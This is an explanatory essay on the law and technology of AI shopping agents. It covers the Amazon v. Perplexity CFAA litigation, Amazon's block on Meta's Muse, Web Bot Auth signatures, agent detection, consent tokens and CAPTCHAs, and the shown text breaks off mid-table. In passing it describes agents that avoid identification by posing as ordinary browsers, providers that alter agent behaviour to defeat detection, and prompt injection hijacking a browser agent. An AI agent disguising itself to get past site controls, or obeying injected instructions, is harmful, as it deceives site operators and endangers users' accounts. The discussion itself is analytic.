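In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that scraping pages open to anyone probably isn't access "without authorization". But according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it and a permanent injunction.

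An agent shopping in a customer's account is behind a password, so *hiQ* does not protect it. *Power Ventures* suggested that Amazon could revoke Perplexity's access by letter, but *Van Buren* gave courts a reason to be wary of extending the Act to people using their own accounts.

### How Comet shops

The Assistant is an optional agent inside Perplexity's Comet browser. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find batteries on Amazon. The browser on her computer loads an Amazon page. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which analyse it and send back an instruction, such as to open a particular link. Her browser then carries out the instruction by sending its own request to Amazon. The Assistant repeats these steps until it finishes the task.

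Perplexity's servers therefore control much of what happens, but they exchange no messages with Amazon's servers. The Ninth Circuit said the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

In late 2024, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents on its site, and Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and California's similar Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

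Amazon said that Comet degraded the shopping experience. SiliconANGLE suggested that Amazon also had tens of billions of dollars in advertising to protect, since software does not look at advertisements the way people do.

### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, found that Amazon was likely to prove that the Assistant entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. She therefore granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues.

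The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and from creating or taking over Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way and certify that it had. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to seek relief. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

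The appeal judges seemed doubtful about Perplexity's case at the June hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reports that they pushed back when Perplexity compared a request made to Comet with a search in Safari or Chrome. Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be handing a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers.

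### The August reversal

The panel nevertheless ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026. In an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, it held that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and it did not go on to decide whether a user's permission is enough.

The court starts from the text of the Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. It reads "whoever" as a person, and the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool and not a person (opinion quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also reads access as entering the computer system itself. The user's browser entered Amazon's system, while Perplexity only received screenshots and returned instructions.

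However, calling the Assistant a tool does little to resolve the question, because the definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes companies, and a company can use a tool to enter a computer. The argument therefore depends mostly on the route the messages took.

The ruling is easier to defend if it rests on two facts, that the user's computer made the connection and that the user directed the work. The first fact is not enough alone, because a criminal who commands a hijacked laptop to log in to a bank has surely accessed the bank, although his own machine never contacted it. Comet differs because the user chose the software and asked for the task.

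The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* by the route, because in that case the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. It also noted that the 2016 opinion had concentrated on authorisation and mostly assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's servers. The route in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial-court decision, was closer to the Assistant's. A browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the court declined to treat that as access. The Assistant does more than the extension did, since it clicks and buys, but Perplexity's servers still don't contact the platform.

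The judges also worried that, on Amazon's theory, users could be prosecuted for shopping with an AI browser. Amazon had sued only Perplexity, but the CFAA is a criminal law, and its definition of the offence applies to everyone. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

The California claim failed for the same reason. The state law defines access more broadly, but the panel held that it still concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. This part of the ruling looks less secure because Perplexity's instructions arguably caused particular requests to reach Amazon, even if the user caused the task as a whole.

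### Harm to Amazon, Perplexity and shoppers

To get a preliminary injunction, a company must also show that it will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer and that it created security risks. According to Cooley, the panel found the argument about price and product choice weak and abstract, and the security argument unconvincing.

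Perplexity had told the trial court that an order could make it lose users, market share and its early lead in AI shopping. The panel accepted that withdrawing a product in which Perplexity had invested heavily would be a serious hardship. The panel also wrote that an order would leave consumers with less choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost).

The judges were weighing Amazon's evidence about one product and did not have to decide whether shopping agents are safe in general. In Visa's tests, agents often bought the wrong item, which suggests that Amazon's worry about bad purchases was reasonable. But a customer who receives the wrong television can usually return it, so the harm is not obviously irreparable.

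Several civil-liberties groups had supported Perplexity for reasons that go beyond shopping. The digital-rights group EFF argued that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's servers, and the court said EFF had explained the system most clearly. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, welcomed the ruling as a protection for independent journalists and researchers, who sometimes study platforms with tools that automate a user's access to her own information. A broad reading of the Act could make those tools illegal.

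### What the ruling left to Amazon

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It ruled only on "access" under the two computer laws, and only for the Assistant as the evidence then described it. It left open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs). HaystackID says the panel also did not rule on a separate fraud provision of the CFAA, because Amazon had not pressed it on appeal.

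According to a footnote in the ruling, the outcome does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Those terms apply to the user, so if she is the one who enters Amazon's site, she is also the one who breaks its rules. Amazon can then suspend her account or sue her for breach of contract, even though the ruling protected users from a different legal risk.

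Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, questions whether Amazon could bring computer-access claims against users. *Power Ventures* and *Van Buren* make that difficult, because a customer has a valid login to her own account, and breaking the terms alone does not violate the Act. The answer would be less clear if Amazon sent her a personal notice to stay out altogether. Goldman thinks websites need some power to exclude hostile visitors, but he also expects them to claim more than they need, which could expose people to legal liability without their knowing it.

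The ruling lifted a court order against Perplexity, though press reports often describe it as allowing Perplexity to shop on Amazon. It gave Comet no right to Amazon's service and did not forbid Amazon from detecting and blocking the Assistant.

Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the Ninth Circuit's judges, in a petition that FindLaw dates to 18 August. Its best new argument concerned vague requests. A user may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, uses her stored login and clicks through the secured pages. When that happens, Amazon wrote, "the user never chose to visit the Amazon store".

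This is a stronger point than the claim about bad prices, because it challenges the idea that the user directs the access. But people often let someone else choose the shop. Someone who sends an assistant out for paper towels has authorised a visit to whichever shop he picks, particularly if she has already given him her account details for that shop. A fairer test would be whether the user had connected her Amazon account to the agent and could expect the agent to use it.

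On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request, presumably the petition for rehearing, and left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The August opinion had only estimated Amazon's chances of winning, so the refusal did not decide the whole case.

Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit "something its own servers contradicted". If that statement concerned how Comet communicates with Amazon, and Amazon can prove it false, the trial court could find that Perplexity did access the site after all.

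### Three designs for a shopping agent

Under the ruling, a provider's liability depends on how it builds its agent. For example, three agents could buy the same batteries through the same Amazon account after Amazon has told each provider to stop, yet their providers' liability could differ.

| Where the agent works | What contacts Amazon | Closest case | Who probably accesses Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
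| A browser on the user's computer | The user's computer | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The user |
| A browser on the provider's servers | The provider's computer | *Power Ventures*, with some doubt | The provider |
| No browser; the provider's software logs in with stored credentials | The provider's computer | *Power Ventures* | The provider |

The first agent is Comet's Assistant, so its provider would probably defeat a CFAA claim, though it could still lose if it exercised much more control than Perplexity did. An agent that chooses shops itself and buys batteries every month without asking would test how much direction the user has to give.

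With the second agent, the user watches a browser that runs in the provider's data centre. The provider's machine sends the requests, so the fact the panel relied on most is absent. This is true even though the user may give the same instruction as Comet's user and Amazon may see nearly the same clicks. Cooley warns of greater risk for agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay.

The provider could still argue that it only rents out a browser and that the user does the browsing. In the *Cablevision* case, which Goldman mentions, a cable company stored television recordings on its own machines at its customers' command. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. The comparison would be weak for an AI agent, however, because the provider's model also determines most of the steps. *Cablevision* was also a copyright case, and the Ninth Circuit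 would not have to follow it.

The third agent's provider keeps the customer's login or a session token (a code that keeps someone logged in) and sends requests straight to Amazon's servers, with no page on a screen and no user at a browser. This closely resembles *Power Ventures*. The provider would almost certainly be the one accessing Amazon, and the earlier letter would have ended any authorisation the provider got from the customer.

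Several other facts could change these results:

- If the agent reads only public pages, *hiQ* probably protects even the second and third designs from a CFAA claim.
- If Amazon has never told the provider to stop, the customer's permission may be enough for now, as it arguably was for Power before Facebook's letter.
- If the provider hides its traffic behind other network addresses, a court may treat it as an active participant. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a company that supplied ticket-buying software and, as he understands the facts, relayed its customers' requests through many addresses.
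- If Amazon cannot show $5,000 in losses, its civil claim fails. In *Power Ventures*, the time Facebook's staff spent on investigating and responding was enough.

A provider can therefore reduce its legal risk by moving the browser onto the customer's computer, without changing anything the customer or Amazon cares about. Where the browser runs seems a poor basis for deciding whose permission counts, although the design can help if it keeps passwords off the provider's servers. Perplexity still receives pictures of the pages, which may show an address or past orders.

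### Trespass to computers

The panel left open tort claims, including trespass to chattels, which does not require a contract or depend on the CFAA's wording about "whoever" accesses a computer. But a platform has to show some actual or threatened injury to its property.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), an auction aggregator's crawler sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day and switched to other addresses when eBay blocked the ones it was using. The judge granted an injunction even though the crawler used only a small part of eBay's capacity. He reasoned that if he allowed it, other companies would send crawlers too, and together they could slow the site down.

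The California Supreme Court took a stricter view in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Intel said that six rounds of critical emails from Ken Hamidi, a former employee, had disrupted its staff's work. By four votes to three, the court held that distraction caused by a message's content is not an injury to the computers that deliver it. It read the *eBay* decision as based on a threat to how the servers worked.

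*Hamidi* rules out most of Amazon's complaints about Comet, because a worse choice of product, a missed advertisement or a lost chance to personalise a page does not slow a server. A claim about total traffic would be stronger. Bain estimates that agents make about 0.4% of online purchases, and platforms say that one agent query can produce twenty times a human visitor's traffic. If both figures held for visits to a single shop, agents would account for about 7% of its traffic, several times the share that worried the judge in *eBay*. That is a very rough guess based partly on hearsay, and Amazon would still need to show that the load threatened its service, even though its servers already cope with the Christmas rush.

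A trespass claim against a provider would also raise the question of who committed the trespass. The panel did not say whether its account of access applies to torts. A court might decide that Perplexity interfered with Amazon's servers by directing thousands of browsers, even though each user made her own connection.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta's AI assistant, Muse, could shop on Amazon when it launched in September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of Sunday 20 September, Amazon began blocking the agent without waiting for a court to rule. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block that night.

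People who had sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup with the message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The wording fits the August ruling closely because it cites a contract rather than a computer-crime law and addresses the customer, whom the Ninth Circuit had identified as the person entering the site.

Constantin collected Amazon's reasons from several press reports. Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would use the shop, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, so that customers see products chosen without regard to their shopping history.

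A spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said more generally that services that buy from other businesses for customers should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about taking part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to travel agencies, which sell airline seats. The comparison supports openness more than it supports giving businesses a veto. A delivery app usually advertises a restaurant's menu and takes a share of the sale, while a customer who sends a friend to collect her dinner doesn't need the restaurant's consent. Muse is like the friend because it uses the customer's own account, but it is also like the app because one company offers it to the public.

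Meta did not respond to reporters who asked about the block, but it had already said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because the information goes into secure storage and the agent can use it without seeing it. That statement is about what the AI can see, so it does not contradict Amazon's objection that Meta collects and keeps the credentials at all. This design may reduce the risk that the model leaks a password in a message, but the storage would still be a target for thieves.

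Secure storage could also matter in court. If Meta stores the logins and runs the browser on its own servers, Muse would fit the second design, and Amazon would have a stronger CFAA claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity. If the browser runs on the customer's device, Meta could rely on the August ruling.

The popup shows that Amazon could recognise at least some of Muse's visits, even though Amazon complains that the agent doesn't identify itself. Amazon must have used other evidence, perhaps network addresses or browsing patterns. Such methods can also mistake a person for an agent, and Meta could try to defeat them by changing the agent's behaviour. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports in its headline that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

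## How an agent proves who runs it

Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself. A website may want to know four things about an agent. When an agent books a flight, for example, the airline may want to know which software is calling, to help trace a faulty version, and which company runs it, so that it has somebody to contact, block or sue. The airline may also want to know which customer the agent is acting for, so that it can choose the right account, and what she has allowed the agent to do, so that it can tell whether she wanted a $900 ticket.

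A login doesn't answer the last two questions, because a thief's software may have the customer's password too.

### Names and network addresses

Sites have mostly identified automated visitors by the user-agent string and by lists of network addresses that bot operators publish. Anyone can fake the string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, may need to use the string to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even if its provider wants sites to recognise the agent.

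Network addresses are harder to fake, but they often belong to someone other than the agent's provider. A provider that rents servers from a cloud host uses addresses that the host owns and has published as its own, so little connects those addresses to the provider. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. An agent that runs on the user's own computer uses the user's home connection. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that neither the address nor the user-agent string distinguishes such an agent from a person.

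A site that blocks an IP address also blocks everyone else who shares it. Nottingham (2025) adds that the blocked visitors don't learn why or what to do about it. A provider could instead agree on a password with individual sites, but it can't do that with every site its users might want to visit.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth lets a provider confirm its agent's name with a digital signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for it in October 2025. The group's main document is now a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google.

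The scheme relies on a key pair, which is two long numbers that a computer generates together. The provider uses the private key to make signatures and keeps it secret. Anyone can use the public key to check those signatures, but not to make new ones. The draft works as follows:

1. The provider generates a key pair and puts the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own web domain.
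2. For each request, the agent's software adds a line called the Signature-Agent header, which contains the address of the provider's domain.
3. The software assembles a short text from parts of the request. The text must include the name of the site it is contacting (or the full address of the page), the Signature-Agent entry, the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the public key, and the label "web-bot-auth".
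4. It signs this text with the private key and sends the signature with the request.
5. The site reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy. It finds the key that matches the fingerprint.
6. The site rebuilds the text from the request it received, tests the signature against the public key, and checks the times.
7. If everything matches, the site decides what to do with the request under its own rules.

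A site can do this checking itself or leave it to the content delivery network in front of it.

Sites identify an agent by the address of its key directory, not by the key itself. A provider can therefore replace a key and still be recognized if it publishes the new key beside the old one and removes the old one later. But it can't quickly cancel a stolen key, because sites keep using their stored copies after the provider deletes the key from the directory, until those copies expire. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a thief could sign as the provider for up to a day after the deletion.

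### One signed request

Suppose an agent whose provider owns the domain agent.example searches for flights at air.example at noon (UTC) on 4 December 2026.

| Part of the request | Value | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method and path | GET, /flights | Asks for the flight search page |
| Authority | air.example | Names the site |
| Signature-Agent | agent.example | Points to the provider's directory |
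| Created | 1796385600 | Noon, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| Expires | 1796385900 | Five minutes later |
| Key ID | Fingerprint of the public key | Selects a key in the directory |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Marks the purpose of the signature |
| Signature | A long string of characters | Lets the site test all the rows above |

This agent signs more than it has to, because the draft recommends including the method and path but doesn't require it. If anyone changes a single character of the signed text, the signature no longer matches. Here is how the airline, or another site, would catch four kinds of misuse:

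| Misuse | What the site finds | Check that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone sends a copy of the request to hotel.example | The signed text names air.example | Signature |
| Someone sends the copy to air.example at 12:10 | The signature matches but is out of date | Expiry time |
| An impostor claims to be agent.example and signs with its own key | The directory at agent.example does not list that key | Key lookup |
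| An impostor changes the Signature-Agent entry on a copied request to its own address | The signed text names agent.example | Signature |

A copy that reaches air.example at 12:03 would pass every check. The airline can prevent this by requiring a nonce, a number that the agent may use only once, and recording the numbers it has seen. Under the draft, each site decides whether to do this.

An agent that signs only the required minimum takes a bigger risk, because its signature is valid for any page and any action on the site until it expires. The recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. Someone who captured a request for the search page could attach its signature to a purchase, though they would still need the customer's login. Encryption makes it hard to capture a request in transit, but any server that relays the request can see the signature. The signature also doesn't cover what the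 agent types into a form, such as passengers' names, unless the agent adds a digest of that content and signs it too.

The key lookup works only if the site stores each key with the address where it was published. Otherwise, an impostor could publish a key at its own address, wait for the site to store it, and then send requests that name agent.example as their source. The site would recognise the key and attribute the requests to agent.example, whose owner could neither see nor stop the deception. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and key together.

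These checks don't stop an impostor who registers a domain that looks like a well-known provider's. The impostor controls that domain, so every check succeeds, and somebody at the airline has to notice that the name is wrong.

Sites should also distinguish a failed check from one they couldn't complete. If the provider's directory is offline, the site can't verify the request, but that isn't evidence of forgery. A missing signature also doesn't show whether the visitor is a bot or a human, or whether it is trying to hide.

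### Registries and agent cards

A directory contains keys but no description of what an agent is for. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card, a short file in which a provider describes its agent. The card can give the agent's name, a contact address, the location of its keys, the name used for it in robots.txt, and how many requests a site should expect. Nearly all the fields are optional.

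The card's "trigger" field would be useful in disputes like the one between Cloudflare and Perplexity. A provider sets it to "fetcher" if a user starts each request and to "crawler" if the software scans sites by itself. But the provider fills in the card, and a valid signature shows only that the card is authentic, so a company could label its crawler a fetcher and still have a valid card.

A registry in this proposal is a list of addresses where sites can find cards. Anyone can publish a registry, for example on an ordinary file server, and an operator can keep its registry private by requiring sites to log in. A site could admit the agents listed in a registry it trusts without investigating each provider.

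The proposal is unfinished. In the June 2026 version, the fields for controlling request rates still have no format, and the privacy section is mostly a note saying that it needs to be written.

The signature draft is further along but behind schedule. According to the charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, specifications on authentication and on information about bots were due to go to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards, in April 2026, and a guide to operating the system was due in August. The working group adopted the signature draft only on 1 September 2026 and had not yet sent it to the steering group. The current version expires on 5 March 2027 unless it is renewed or replaced.

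### Who signs today

Companies have begun using the scheme before the standard is finished, but few agents identify themselves reliably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 prominent agents. Only seven publish a stable user-agent string and a list of network addresses that sites can check. Six use strings like Chrome's and run from home or local addresses, so their traffic looks like a person's. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests.

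The index describes what companies document, not how much traffic each agent produces, so it doesn't show what share of agent visits carries a signature. Thirteen of the 30 are business automation platforms, some of which may seldom visit other companies' websites. If ChatGPT Agent is much more popular than the others, the share of signed visits could be well above one in thirty.

More companies can now sign or check requests. In late 2025, Amazon's cloud division began offering to sign requests from agents that use its rented browsers, and added signature checks to its firewall. Wang and colleagues report that bot-detection companies have begun to support Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare runs a programme in which operators can register verified bots.

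Providers have a reason not to sign their agents, because a signature makes it easy for sites to refuse them. A distinctive user-agent string would have made Comet's Assistant easy to refuse in the same way. Providers are more likely to sign if sites offer signed agents benefits such as fewer tests or faster access.

A site can also try to recognise agents that don't cooperate. Wang and colleagues built a website with pages for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum. They ran seven agents on it for 1,000 trials each and had 56 students do the same tasks. The agents' browsers were often too alike to tell apart, but their behaviour differed. Some pasted text where a person would type, repeatedly deleted and retyped it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on these differences detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot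 detection caught only one.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for six agents in *Whose Agent Are You?* by combining the agents' behaviour with the timing and technical details of their requests. Their classifier identified every agent correctly from the full record of a visit. After only three requests, it scored just over 60% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications.

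Both teams tested their classifiers on their own websites, with agents they already knew. Real sites are visited by many other agents, and providers can change how their agents behave. These methods are also better at identifying the software than at identifying the company running it. Both studies included Browser Use and Skyvern, which are open source, so a site operator who detects either one still can't tell who is running it.

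### What a signature leaves unproved

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from the provider's directory signed the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

If a thief uses an honest provider's agent to log in to an airline with a customer's stolen password, the agent signs his requests just as it would sign the customer's. It also keeps signing if a malicious page takes control of it through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents it covers.

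The scheme deliberately doesn't authenticate the user. The working group's charter puts this out of scope, and according to the draft, a key tied to one person would let sites track that person. Cloudflare's "Hashed User ID" distinguishes between accounts that use the same agent, but it doesn't show what each user allowed the agent to do.

Signatures don't even establish delegation between two pieces of software. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser, and both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

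The working group doesn't handle reputation either. A site can keep its own record of how each signed agent behaves, but a provider with a bad record can start again under a new domain for a few dollars. Signatures are therefore better for admitting agents a site already trusts than for excluding bad ones, which gives sites a reason to use approved lists.

### Ways to prove the user's consent

The usual way to delegate access online is OAuth, the standard that lets a person connect an app to an existing account. The agent would send the customer to the airline's login page, where she would sign in and approve a list of permissions. The airline would then give the agent a token, a code that works only for those permissions and that she can cancel later. This would address one of the banks' main objections, because she would not have to give the agent provider her password.

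OAuth works only if the airline supports it and accepts the agent provider. OAuth can record the user's consent, but it doesn't let her overrule the platform.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth with credentials for agents. One token identifies the user and another describes the agent. A third, the delegation token, connects the two and lists what the agent may do. For the flight, it might allow the agent to book one economy seat for Friday at no more than $400. The airline could check these limits before taking the order, and the signed record could help settle a later dispute.

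People rarely give instructions that precisely. South and colleagues suggest translating ordinary language into permissions that software can check. But a user who asks for "something cheap" might approve a $400 limit without thinking about luggage fees, and the token would then prove she consented to a limit she hadn't understood. She also has to reveal more about herself than she would with Web Bot Auth alone. The OAuth working group is still considering what agents need from the standard, and its July 2026 session programme included a talk on use cases and gaps in agent authorisation (IETF, 2026).

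*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Others could use the identifier to look up information about the system or find whom to contact after an incident. A provider's signature may cover millions of sessions, so an identifier for each one would help an investigator find the session that bought the wrong ticket. The identifier could also lead to the user if the provider kept the right records, but it would not by itself prove what she had approved.

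Payment companies have a more direct interest in consent, because someone has to bear the cost of a disputed purchase. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, with keys that Visa makes available to merchants. An agent can use the protocol to show whether it has come to browse or to pay, and to pass on details that help the merchant recognise the customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them "agentic tokens", which replace the real card number and limit how the agent can use the card.

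Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which it developed with payment companies including Mastercard and PayPal, records a user's consent in signed "mandates". If the user is present, she signs a mandate for the exact basket. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs one with conditions, such as a price limit. The shop or card issuer can then compare the purchase with what she signed.

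Mandates come closest to proving what the user allowed, but they cover only purchases, so they wouldn't help the eBay user whose agent only compiled a list of watches. Even with a mandate, an agent can stay within every written limit and still buy a television that doesn't fit on the wall. Mandates also make the payment networks another group of companies whose approval an agent may need.

### Anonymity

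At the working group's meeting in Montreal in November 2025, several engineers questioned whether sites should identify bots at all. The minutes (IETF, 2025) record Eric Rescorla's view that anonymous browsing is good and that the group should protect sites from heavy traffic without helping them discriminate between particular bots. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could block it or show it different prices.

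*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) adds that a government site, for example, might block bots that track police activity, and a housing site might block bots that look for discrimination.

Signing may become hard to avoid, though defenders of Web Bot Auth can reply that it is voluntary. Meunier and Major write that an agent that does not want to identify itself should not use their protocol, and that a missing signature gives a site no grounds for suspicion. But they can't control how sites treat unsigned agents. If most of the agents that sites welcome sign, sites may start to block the rest. Lawmakers could also require agents to identify themselves, as some have proposed.

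In Rescorla and Barnes's proposal, a bot's operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the operator meets a published policy, such as being a registered company. The anchor then gives the bot a signed endorsement. When the bot visits a new site, it shows that it has a valid endorsement from that anchor by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that reveals nothing else. The site, or a service working for it, then issues a credential for a limited number of requests. Each proof contains a code that stays the same for one endorsement at one site during a set period, so the bot can't reuse the endorsement to get a second allowance.

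The site learns which anchor vouched for the bot but not which bot it is. It can limit each bot's requests, but it can't keep a list of banned bots or audit what one of them has done. If one of an anchor's thousand customers misbehaves, the site can either wait for that customer to reach its limit or stop accepting the anchor, which would also exclude the other 999. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that network addresses and fingerprinting may still reveal who is visiting, and results from Kang and colleagues suggest this is a real weakness. The proposal is also at an early stage and has had little security analysis.

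According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge on a privacy-first anti-bot protocol*, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify were building Private Access Control Tokens in June 2026. The tokens would let sites check that a visitor is a person or an authorised agent without tracking the visitor. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* justifies the design by arguing that bots do harm because they operate at scale, so a site needs to know only whether a visitor is staying within a reasonable limit.

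That reasoning applies better to crawlers and spam than to agents working in customers' accounts. A single unauthorised bank transfer does harm however fast the agent works, and the bank already knows who owns the account. Anonymity matters most on public pages, where Consumer Reports' bot would work.

### Small developers and approved lists

A small developer can produce the signature cheaply with a domain, a key pair and free software. This costs less than buying a dedicated block of addresses, and Meunier and Major intend the protocol for small agents as well as large ones.

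A site can verify the name of an independent developer's agent and still not know who the developer is. At the Montreal meeting, Gillmor predicted that Web Bot Auth might give well-resourced providers easier access while everyone else kept struggling to get past bot filters. Alissa Cooper said that commercial companies would be fine and that the group should concentrate on well-intentioned independent developers with few resources. Mark Nottingham, who had presented the case for the work, agreed that reputations built up over time could concentrate bot traffic among a few operators. Meunier replied that the group also wanted to give bots fair access to the internet.

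EFF objects more broadly that if sites admit only a preapproved list of signed bots, they can charge for a place on it and exclude competitors or critics as easily as abusive bots. Researchers, archivists and startups that can't pay would lose access to public pages.

With Web Bot Auth, providers publish their own keys on their own domains, anybody can run a registry, and each site chooses which registries to trust, so no central list is required. Under its charter, the working group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". *DRAFT Charter*, an earlier version, warned against new "choke points" around the identity of software other than browsers.

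Even with an open format, a few list-keepers could become powerful, because small sites are unlikely to assess thousands of agents themselves. Many will presumably accept whatever their content delivery network recommends. Cloudflare already keeps a list of verified bots, and its employees helped write both the signature draft and the registry proposal. The company would be well placed to run a list that many sites follow, though its employees' involvement doesn't show that the designs favour it.

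Anonymous credentials would not remove the problem, because an anchor can refuse a developer just as a list-keeper can. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few anchors, and they suggest that a large content delivery network might run its own anchor. They also propose that anchors publish their policies, so a developer could at least find out what requirements she had to meet. Guerreiro and colleagues specify how a registry's operator can notify sites that it has deleted an agent, but not what would justify the deletion.

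## Tests for a human visitor

Few agents sign their requests, so many websites still try to tell people from software. The oldest tool for this is the CAPTCHA (short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), a puzzle that should be easy for a person and hard for a program. Sites put it in front of steps that attackers often automate, such as opening accounts, logging in and paying.

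Designers have had to change CAPTCHA puzzles each time software became able to solve them. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the history from distorted text to grids of photographs, and then to small games in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons.

### Scores instead of puzzles

Newer tests often show no puzzle. Version 3 of Google's reCAPTCHA records how a visitor uses a site and gives each request a score between 0.0 (very likely a bot) and 1.0 (very likely a genuine visitor). The site decides how to respond to a low score, for example by asking for a second proof of identity or refusing the request. Google does not publish how it weighs the evidence.

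Cloudflare's Turnstile focuses more on the browser. It has the browser run small tasks in the background, such as a short calculation, and checks for the features and quirks of an ordinary browser and for signs of human behaviour. A browser that passes receives a token, which the site verifies with Cloudflare. If the checks are inconclusive, the visitor may have to tick a box.

A visit from an ordinary browser is weak evidence of a person, because an agent can work inside one, as Comet's does. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI browsers sneak past blockers and paywalls* points out that a site that tries to block such agents may block people too.

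How a visitor behaves during a test seems to be better evidence of whether they are human than a correct answer is. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared people and agents on two kinds of image CAPTCHA. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.77), but the sequence of their clicks and their switches between rows and columns reliably distinguished them.

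### Presence and authorisation

All these tests ask whether a person is present. When a customer delegates a task, the site needs to know whether a person authorised the agent, and she may be asleep while it works. Four visitors to the same checkout page show the difference:

| Visitor | Person present? | Authorised? | Picture puzzle | Behaviour score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
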